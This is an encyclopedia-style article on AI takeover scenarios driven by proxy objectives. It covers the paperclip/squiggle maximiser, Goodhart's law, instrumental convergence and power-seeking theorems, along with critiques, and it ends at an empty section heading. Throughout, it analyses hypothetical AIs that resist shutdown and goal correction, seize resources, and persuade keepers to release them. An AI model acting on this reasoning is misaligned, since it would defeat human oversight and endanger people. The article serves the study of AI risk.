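# Irreversible convergence of the world under an optimiser with a proxy objective

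## The claim and the ideas it uses

Irreversible convergence under a proxy objective is a scenario in the literature on risks from artificial intelligence (AI) in which a very capable system pursues an aim that resembles, but differs from, what people want. The system gathers matter, energy and influence because these help with the aim, and it blocks attempts at correction because a corrected system would do less to achieve its current aim. Eventually it puts nearly everything within reach to one repeated use, and nobody can restore what was there before. In the best-known version, that use is making paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave a short version in *Existential Risks*, where people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

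### Four links

The claim is a chain of four links, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

1. The objective is only a proxy, a stand-in that matches what people want in familiar cases and parts from it elsewhere. This fails if people really do want a single thing, say as many happy lives of one kind as possible, and the system pursues exactly that.
2. Pursuing the proxy creates pressure to take resources and resist correction. This fails if governments hand a crop-planning system all the world's farmland and keep a working off switch, and it plants the one highest-yielding crop everywhere until the seed of every other crop has died out.
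3. Strong optimisation leads to a uniform end state. This fails if the system maximises the number of different molecules in existence, as a stand-in for progress in chemistry, and leaves a world as varied as it can make it.
4. The result is irreversible. This fails if the machines cover the Earth with copies of one device and then wear out within ten years, and survivors replant from a seed store.

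The famous stories include all four links, so it is easy to mistake support for one link for support for the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) objects to this and says that each step from a first failure to a permanent outcome needs its own argument, and that evidence of serious harm is not in itself evidence of permanent harm. Someone who gives the first link a probability of 0.8, and each later link 0.8 if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a probability of about 0.41.

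### Optimisers and maximisers

An optimiser is a system or process that steers the world towards states that score higher on some objective, and the objective is whatever determines the scores. An optimiser doesn't need feelings. *The Problem*, a statement of the case for alarm by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but always plays to win.

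A utility function expresses an objective by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, explains its use with a robot that has to divide its time between chess and draughts. To choose, the robot needs some rate of exchange between the two games. When outcomes are uncertain, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The expected utility of an action *a* is therefore EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), summed over the outcomes *s*.

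Real systems may not contain any such function. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to end up behaving as if they did, because an agent without consistent preferences can lose resources and get nothing back. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will pay to travel in circles. Bostrom (2012) is less sure, and points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent preferences if it never meets anyone ready to exploit them.

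A maximiser is an optimiser for which more of its objective is always better, while a satisficer stops at "good enough". Even with a modest goal, a maximiser can keep gathering resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has the goal of making just 32 paperclips. Suppose utility is 1 if 32 sound paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and that after one count the agent is 99.9% sure of success. A second count would make it 99.99% sure, and each further count would add less than the one before. As long as no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and gathering the means to check. A satisficer with a threshold of 99% would have stopped after the first count.

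### Goodhart's law

School testing is an everyday example of a proxy going wrong. An education ministry wants children to learn but cannot observe learning directly, so it uses test scores, which are a fair guide while little depends on them. When the ministry ties school budgets to the scores, teachers drill students on old papers and drop whatever the test leaves out. Scores rise, but children learn no more than before, or less.

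This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take as their starting point in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, but attempts to state the law mathematically are only a few years old.

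*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses G for the true goal and M for the proxy, and distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law by which optimisation pressure on M can make it diverge from G.

- Regressional: M is G plus noise, so whoever selects for high M also selects for noise. If learning and luck vary equally and independently along bell curves, pupils who score 20 points above average are on average only 10 points ahead in learning.
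- Extremal: very high values of M occur only in unusual conditions, where the old relation between M and G no longer holds.
- Causal: whoever acts to raise M disturbs what connected it to G. A teacher who trains general test-taking skill weakens the connection, and one who alters the marks cuts it.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different aims, games the measure. A head teacher who alters marks to win money from the ministry belongs here.

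The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild. In the bell-curve case the ministry still does better by picking higher scorers, though it gains less than it would expect from their scores. The extremal kind matters most in arguments about powerful optimisers. People who set up a proxy check it against the cases they have, which are ordinary ones. Suppose that in existing schools an extra hour of test practice goes with slightly higher scores and slightly better-educated children. If the ministry then searched every possible timetable for the one with the highest scores, it might find one that has children practising papers all day for twelve years, which no school in its data did.

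Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways for this to happen. The rule may have been a simplification all along, as when a straight line fits the middle of a curve and selection pushes out to where the curve bends. Or the world may work differently past some boundary. For example, the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct near the ground is wrong higher up. A weak optimiser may never leave the range in which its designers tested the proxy, so the break can come suddenly as a system grows stronger. This makes it harder to anticipate than regressional error, a point that *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes in warning against "optimizing too hard".

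None of this shows that a proxy must lead to disaster. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning roughly how often very large gaps between the two occur. The first link of the chain alone therefore does not determine how much damage results.

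### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so that a brilliant machine could have nearly any aim. It is his answer to the objection that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would also notice that its aim was foolish. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could understand perfectly well what its makers had meant and still have no reason to act on it. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

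The thesis is about what is possible. Its proponents need a further argument to establish how likely any particular way of building AI is to produce a bad goal. MIRI offers an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproductive success and left humans with, among other things, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI's researchers expect training to instil in AI systems similarly unpredictable proxies for whatever it rewards. The strength of the analogy depends on how closely training resembles natural selection, and they concede that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

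The pressure in the second link comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same means. The early source is Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. His "drives" are tendencies that he expects in almost any sufficiently advanced system unless designers counteract them:

- to improve itself;
- to behave like the rational agent of economics;
- to protect its utility function from change, and its measurement of utility from corruption;
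- to protect itself from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro derived most of these from a robot built only to play chess. Improving its algorithms would make it play better from then on. It would play less chess if its goal changed, so it has reason to keep its present goal. A robot that maximised its internal count of games won could raise the count without playing, so a robot that aims at real wins has to keep the count accurate. The robot can't play if it is switched off, and with more space, time, matter and free energy it could play more games or play them better. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) adds that a chess player should copy itself if that would let it play more.

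Bostrom keeps the idea but dislikes the word "drive". He notes that people file tax returns to avoid trouble with their other plans, but nobody says they have a drive to file them. He lists five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He also explains why a system might seek resources without limit. Once it can build self-copying space probes, a single successful launch is enough to settle a large part of the observable universe, so expansion is worthwhile even if the extra matter is worth very little. A system whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use distant matter for computers and defences.

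These arguments depend on conditions, several of which Bostrom states. An agent that can't easily expand may do better to use what it has, and rivals of similar strength may already have taken everything else. An agent may also rewrite its own goals, for instance to make a promise credible to others. Some goals don't fit the pattern, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. The second link is therefore strongest for a system with a goal that reaches far into the future, no serious rivals and very advanced technology.

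Instrumental convergence explains why an optimiser would gather matter, but not what it would make from it. Whether the world becomes uniform depends on how the objective assigns scores. If each additional unit of some product adds the same amount to the score, the arrangement of matter with the highest score per kilogram is best nearly everywhere, and a maximiser repeats it until the matter runs out. If the score depends on many different things, each with diminishing returns, the best use of the next kilogram keeps changing and the world stays mixed. A mixed world can still be deadly. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and compared this to the story of King Midas. Those other variables could include air pressure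 and temperature, and extreme values of either would kill people.

### Existential risk

A danger on this scale is usually called an existential risk, which Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half matters here because a machine that has taken over the world might itself count as intelligent life that began on Earth. Bostrom so lists badly designed superintelligence both among sudden extinctions and among "shrieks", futures in which an advanced civilisation arrives but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. A uniform end state would be an extreme case of a shriek.

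Extinction alone would not serve as the definition. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to lie in dying out too early. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) sorted existential risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. A uniform world that still contains a thinking machine most closely fits flawed realisation, in which civilisation reaches the height of its technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value ever comes about, and judging this requires a view on what is valuable. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put things right afterwards, whether because of physical loss, active resistance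 by the system or people's dependence on it.

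## The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip example could be credited to either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Bostrom, who both put it in writing in 2003. On 11 March, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, posted a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote that the hostile AIs he had in mind would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". It was a passing remark, and he didn't present the image as new. Bostrom gave a fuller version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper for a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July.

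Bostrom must have written the paper some time before the conference, so the gap of four and a half months doesn't settle who thought of the idea first. He cites Yudkowsky twice in it, on other subjects, and credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that as far as he knew the idea was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message he remembered writing. Nobody seems to have found it. The editors of the wiki on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk, first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and finally Yudkowsky's post.

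### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips twice. He first warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have human motives. He says it could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He explains how it might get such a goal only later in the paper, where a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine then transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

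In the next sentence, which people seldom quote, Bostrom adds that such a mistake could, "more subtly", produce a state of affairs that looks desirable now but is a "false utopia", in which things essential to human flourishing "have been irreversibly lost". This future need not be uniform, and nobody has to die in it. For example, a superintelligence could give everyone health, comfort and endless entertainment, and ensure that nobody ever has to make an important decision again. Bostrom doesn't specify what would make the loss irreversible. A system that guards its goal would resist anyone who wanted the old life back. Dependence on the system could also be enough, if after three generations nobody remembered how to run a farm or a hospital.

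Bostrom still concludes that the overall risk seems smallest if people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology in war.

### From the goal to the conversion of the Earth

Suppose a stationery company puts an AI in charge of its factory, and the AI's final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The story requires that this goal have no upper limit and that the AI value nothing else. The orthogonality thesis implies that such an AI is possible, as are many others. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper on the subject, mentions one whose only goal is to dance the Macarena. At this stage the story only needs such an AI to be possible, but anyone who uses it as a forecast must also explain why a real system would have a single goal with no upper limit.

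In an early version of LessWrong's entry, a machine of roughly human ability starts by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them or manufacturing them. It then works out that a more intelligent version of itself would make more, so it improves itself repeatedly. The assumption is that these gains compound and take the system far past human ability before anyone intervenes. Bostrom thought that going from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the current version of the same wiki entry, makes this assumption optional. In a society largely run by AI systems, one of them might take over the rest with "some relatively narrow-domain trick". The entry gives no example of such a trick, so this route is much vaguer than the original one.

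If the engineers notice some odd purchases and try to switch the AI off, it has a reason to protect itself, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. To stop them, it has to know about the switch and be able to interfere with its use. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and could kill, persuade or block other agents. He thinks that even one confined to a text interface might talk its keepers into letting it out, and cites as preliminary evidence Yudkowsky's AI Box Experiment, in which a person played the AI. The experiment gives some evidence of how easily people can be persuaded, though little of what machines will try to do.

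The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to this part of the story. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he accuses people who tell such stories of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart, he argues, is not the same as wanting something. But the paperclip machine isn't trying to dominate anyone. It obstructs the engineers for the same reason a chess program defends its king. Bostrom and Pinker agree that intelligence doesn't supply goals, and Pinker's remark is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine will want power for its own sake.

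Once the engineers can no longer interfere, the AI gathers steel, then energy and land, then everything else. A separate mathematical literature examines whether most goals would favour gathering resources in this way. The goal of making paperclips fairly clearly would, provided that the AI can turn almost any matter into something useful without using many resources. Bostrom lists molecular manufacturing, which builds objects from individual molecules, and self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. If either were impossible or required vast resources, the AI might do best to trade with people for a long time.

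A paperclip maximiser converts the world if every extra paperclip adds the same amount to its score and nothing subtracts from it. People die because the machine can use their farmland and their atoms. In Bostrom's version, factories cover the Earth, whereas popular retellings have heaps of paperclips. Factories make sense while raw material remains, because a working factory produces more paperclips than could be made from the metal in its walls. The result is irreversible because the dead and the species they lived among are gone, and the machine would resist any survivors who tried to rebuild.

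The story's conclusion depends mostly on its middle step, in which the machine gains overwhelming power. Without that power, the machine would be no more dangerous than a badly run factory. LessWrong's editors seem to have come to a similar view. In their entry, they originally wrote that any future AI of general ability would destroy us unless it had something close to human values. They later limited this claim to an AI "with full power over the lightcone", meaning the whole region of space that it could ever affect.

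### Why the machine would keep its goal

Bostrom argues that such an intelligent system would not eventually tire of paperclips, although people commonly expect it to. An agent judges its options by the goals it has when it chooses. If its top goal is X, and becoming an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, it will not rationally choose to become that agent.

Suppose the engineers offer to change the AI's goal from paperclips to staples. The AI expects to make a billion paperclips if it refuses, and a thousand paperclips and a billion staples if it accepts. It refuses because it judges both futures by its current goal, which counts only paperclips, even though it would score the second future very highly after the change.

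Bostrom introduced the argument as reassurance that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly. He gives the example of a human friend, who would not want to become someone who will hurt you. The same reasoning applies to any goal, so a bad one would be very hard to correct.

Bostrom limits the argument to systems with a definite, declared goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Human beings, he writes, have a "complicated evolved mental ecology" of competing drives, plans and ideals that change with circumstances. There is often no obvious way to tell what a person's top goal is, and there may not be one, so for people "the above reasoning need not apply". Bostrom took this as a reason to build superintelligence with an explicit top goal. Developers have since trained large neural networks and adjusted the resulting behaviour, without stating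 a top goal in the program. If such systems have motives as mixed as people's, the argument applies to them much less well. It could apply again if further training or self-modification made their motives more consistent, as Omohundro's argument about agents that waste resources travelling in circles suggests would happen.

Even where it applies, the argument covers only changes the system deliberately makes to its own goal. The goal might still drift through faulty copying, or engineers might alter it while the system is too weak to stop them.

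### Two readings

In Bostrom's account, the programmers give the machine the wrong goal and it pursues exactly that goal, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. In a failure of inner alignment, people aim at one goal but the system learns another, because the rewards it gets in training also fit a different goal. According to the Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky has since stated that his intended lesson was about inner alignment. In a 2018 tweet he described an AI whose utility function looks random to people and happens to assign the most "utility per gram" to tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip. The wiki's editors renamed the machine a "squiggle maximiser" so that readers wouldn't think someone had asked it to make paperclips.

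The squiggles are tiny because smaller objects take less material, so the AI can make more of them. A gram of steel makes one or two ordinary paperclips, but if the goal also counts a clip-shaped speck of a thousand iron atoms as a paperclip, the same gram makes about 10¹⁹. An AI that somebody really had told to maximise paperclips would therefore look for the smallest object that its goal counts as one. Either kind of failure can end in a universe of squiggles, so we can't tell from the end state which one occurred.

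They call for different remedies, though. If people specified the wrong goal, they can try to write a better one, perhaps with limits on energy use and a rule against harming anyone. A better specification doesn't help if the system never acquired the specified goal. For example, a company might reward an AI for helpful answers, but the AI might come to value some pattern in its inputs that accompanied the rewards. While it is weak, it gives helpful answers to get the pattern. Once it is strong enough, it could make the pattern directly and in bulk. A molecular squiggle doesn't resemble anything people wanted, so it can be a proxy objective only through this kind of association with reward.

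Yudkowsky's later statement can't settle what readers should have understood in 2003. His post to the Extropians list was too brief to indicate how the AI got its goal, and Bostrom's paper plainly describes a design mistake. It is clearer to treat them as two scenarios. The inner reading fits present methods better, because developers now train systems, whereas Bostrom imagined programmers writing a goal down. It also needs more evidence, because its supporters must show that training tends to produce an open-ended goal of this kind, when it could instead produce a messy collection of habits.

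### "It would know what we meant"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a system achieving its goal by means that its makers would hate. An account of the book published by the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, explains that the means are perverse only "to us", because the human programmers failed to foresee every way of reaching the goal. One objection is that a superintelligence would surely understand that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclip factories. Bostrom's reply, as *Superintelligence 12* summarises it, is that the machine does understand this, but its goal is what they programmed.

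That much follows from the orthogonality thesis, but one reader commenting below that guide went further. Suppose a machine is told to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that if the machine can't understand the part about killing people, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips" either.

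This is a good argument against the version in which programmers get a machine to grasp one concept perfectly but none of the others. Bostrom anticipated it in 2003, when he suggested that people could reduce the danger from clumsy wording by asking a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request. This helps only if the system's goal is to do what they intended. The objection therefore weakens the outer reading considerably but barely affects the inner one, in which the machine understands both the instruction and the intention and acts on neither.

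### A goal with a fixed target

Bostrom argued in 2014 that asking for exactly a million paperclips, another obvious remedy, would still leave the machine with a use for the rest of the planet. It could never be quite certain of its count, since it might even have hallucinated the whole batch, so it would keep building sensors and computers to inspect the pile. He had made the same argument about 32 paperclips two years earlier. *Superintelligence 12* lists this under Bostrom's heading of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into equipment for its goal at human expense.

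The machine has a limited target, but it will keep checking indefinitely to become more certain that it has met it. It does so because its objective has no penalty for extra checking and no deadline. Changing either feature would change the result.

A machine that must produce ten million paperclips every year might recount this year's total a few thousand times and put the chance of an error at one in a billion. Seizing a national power grid would let it recount more thoroughly, but there is, say, a one in a thousand chance that people would fight back and wreck next year's production. Its objective therefore favours leaving the grid alone. This restraint lasts only while people have some chance of winning, so it would be weakest in the kind of system that Bostrom had in mind.

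Deadlines are more promising. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to enhance its mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk, but once the milk arrived it might still start checking that it had succeeded. If the goal is instead to have the milk delivered within ten minutes, nothing the AI does after that can change whether it succeeded, so it has no motive to keep checking. Expected utility then gives it no reason to take over the world, or to switch itself off. Within the ten minutes, a very powerful system could still do something drastic to secure the milk.

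Readers of *Superintelligence 12* suggested other limits, such as a cap on energy, a boundary that the machine may not cross, or a rule that 89 to 95% certainty is enough. One remarked that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a maximiser that never stopped computing, but a machine with its own power stations would not need anybody to pay. The person who proposed the caps conceded that Bostrom discusses very similar ideas at length and still finds such a system extremely difficult to constrain. Bostrom's reply holds up against a pure maximiser of certainty, but it does not show that every limited goal is dangerous, since a goal with a date or a threshold does not call for endless maximisation.

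### The Riemann hypothesis

An example usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, also involves a task with an end. According to the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*, Minsky suggested that an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. In its version, the machine uses up the solar system, as in Bostrom's 2002 story.

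Unlike a paperclip maximiser, whose objective can always be increased further, Minsky's machine has to find a single answer. The Earth is only a means to that end, and if the machine found the answer early, it would have no further use for the supercomputers unless its objective also included ever greater certainty. The danger comes from not knowing in advance how much computing the answer will take.

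In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a report that the work took months of repeated, expert-guided exchanges with Claude.

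So an AI system has now done the task in the story without consuming the solar system. This refutes the idea that settling the hypothesis takes a planet's worth of computers, and shows that an AI can do very hard mathematics as a bounded job, with a person choosing the direction and deciding when the job is over. It doesn't test Minsky's mechanism, which needs a system that pursues the answer regardless of the consequences and has the power to seize what it lacks. Nothing suggests that Claude had such a goal, and it plainly had no such power. Nobody could have counted on the task needing so few resources, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a solution in about 2035.

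The checking of the proof is a useful comparison with the machine that never stops counting. Lean's acceptance of a file is only a proxy for the theorem being true, because the file might prove a subtly different statement or exploit a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore compared the statement using two independent tools. They also ran several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, on an inert copy of the proof that malicious code in the original couldn't reach. Two of the checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, but that result takes set theory for granted. A maximiser of certainty would have gone on to check set theory, whereas the mathematicians declared "full confidence" after about a day and congratulated Alpöge.

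Yudkowsky still took the news as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, he argues that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He is concerned about the planning step of the paperclip story, where a system improves itself until nobody can stop it. The proof is evidence that AI has become much more capable at tasks with checkable answers, but it has little bearing on whether such a capable system would also have an unlimited goal.

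## The theorem that most goals reward keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples that nearly any goal favours gathering resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to prove a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2021. Their result bears only on the second link of the chain, the pressure to take resources and resist correction.

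### The model

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. ("Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the present state.) A reward function gives each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γᵏ. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total discounted reward.

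Turner and colleagues fix the states and the rule, leave the reward function open, and ask what optimal policies tend to have in common. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(*s*) be the expected total that an optimal policy earns from state *s* under the reward function R. The power of *s* is then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, over which the agent has no control. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Someone with money has a lot of power in this sense, and someone tied to a chair has very little.

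### The shutdown example

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it "off" for good, or stay on and then settle for good in state A, B or C. The agent is very patient (γ is close to 1), so only its final state matters. The rewards of the four final states are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and the agent knows them and heads for the highest. Ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4. If staying on gave the agent a choice of 99 states instead of three, it would be optimal with probability 99%.

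If the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The "on" state, where the agent can still choose, has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

The result depends on the agent's patience. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state. If being on has its own random reward, drawn in the same way as the reward for being off, the agent shuts down half the time.

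The general argument works even if the rewards aren't drawn independently. Suppose "off" has a reward of 10 and A, B and C have 6, 3 and 0. This agent shuts down, but it would stay on if the 10 swapped places with any of the other three numbers. The four numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, and "off" has the 10 in only six of them. Turner and colleagues call the full set of arrangements an orbit. When they write that "most" reward functions favour staying on, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down.

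The theorem holds whenever relabelling some states would turn the smaller set of options into part of the larger one. For a patient agent, the options that matter are the states, or cycles of states, in which it could remain forever. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, though few resemble the game's actual score.

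In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about an early version of the work, Turner admitted that one of his results was "a bit tautological" and softened his language. The later version isn't open to quite the same complaint, because in it the optimal action doesn't always lead to greater power. The paper's appendix has a small environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the move to greater power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

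### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about optimal policies, which training rarely produces. It also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its world, and it requires a symmetry that irregular random events can easily break. Turner and colleagues state these limitations and add that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

A bigger problem is that counting arrangements doesn't predict what engineers will build. The count gives all 24 arrangements equal weight, but a company that wants its system to switch off after a job will try to give "off" the highest reward. The other arrangements then matter only to the extent that the company is likely to produce one by mistake. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argues that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.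 That may well be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Finally, keeping options open is very different from taking over the world. The agent in the example loses nothing by staying on, and nobody tries to stop it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they present this as an extrapolation.

### Agents that are not optimal

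*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It calls a decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, retargetable if rearranging the setting can redirect the procedure from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every setting that makes an agent shut down has three rearrangements that make it stay on, and no two shutdown settings share any of these. Then in every orbit, at least three times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutting down. The ratio in the shutdown example can therefore hold even for agents that are far from optimal.

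A procedure that ignores its setting and always shuts down is not retargetable, but one that picks a final state at random is. The random procedure remains switched on three times out of four, yet it has no goal of staying on and would do nothing to stop an engineer from switching it off. The theorem is therefore about where agents end up, and the claim that they would resist being switched off needs further support.

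Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that more capable training methods will be more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An older learning algorithm called DQN doesn't get out of the first room whatever value the designers put on the items, so they can't redirect it to another room. Suppose instead that an algorithm can explore three more rooms but stays in the first because a key is worth more than a sword. The designers can swap the two values, and it will leave to fetch the sword. The suggestion is plausible, since people want systems that they can point at many tasks, but it doesn't establish how often people would choose a setting that leads to harm.

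By then Turner had also come to doubt that a reward function describes well what a trained system pursues. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. This weakens any argument that uses the 2021 theorem to infer a claim about "most AI systems" from one about "most reward functions". They also speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals, which, if true, would restore much of the argument.

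### The philosophers' objections

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom conflated: that power would be useful to a superintelligence that had it, and that it would be rational for the superintelligence to pursue power. Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

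Gallow therefore imagines a superintelligence called Sia, gives her random desires and works out what she would do. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is doing nothing. He does find that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to further choices. These biases can be slight. In one example with three acts, Sia picks the most predictable act about 38% of the time, against 33% if she had no bias. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require keeping one's present desires at all.

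The bias towards further choices agrees with the theorem. Suppose each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to every later one, so if there are many prizes, she almost always passes up the first. But the bias is not towards survival. If she can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and survivors get to choose again, the same reasoning makes her more likely to play.

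Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that a catastrophe requires agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He has many uses for money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take the risk from AI more seriously, make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. Staying switched on is also compatible with any purpose, including saving the whales.

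Thorstad's best objection is to how the argument counts states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the waking world has three, the argument that gave a probability of 3/4 for staying on now gives 10/13 for going to sleep. Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then engineers could make an AI safe by adding more sheep-counting states. Or they could reply that any sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. That is surely right, but it gives up the assumption that made shutdown look unlikely, which is that rewards are assigned to states regardless of what the states are.

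He also denies that rearranging an agent's values is a guide to what the actual agent will do. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to becoming one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more arrangements would favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He expects something similar of well-trained AI, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The old lady example is a good answer to anyone who treats the count of arrangements as a probability. The refusal is much weaker evidence, because a system may act differently when it has a task to finish, and experiments on its behaviour are a better guide.

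### A partial defence

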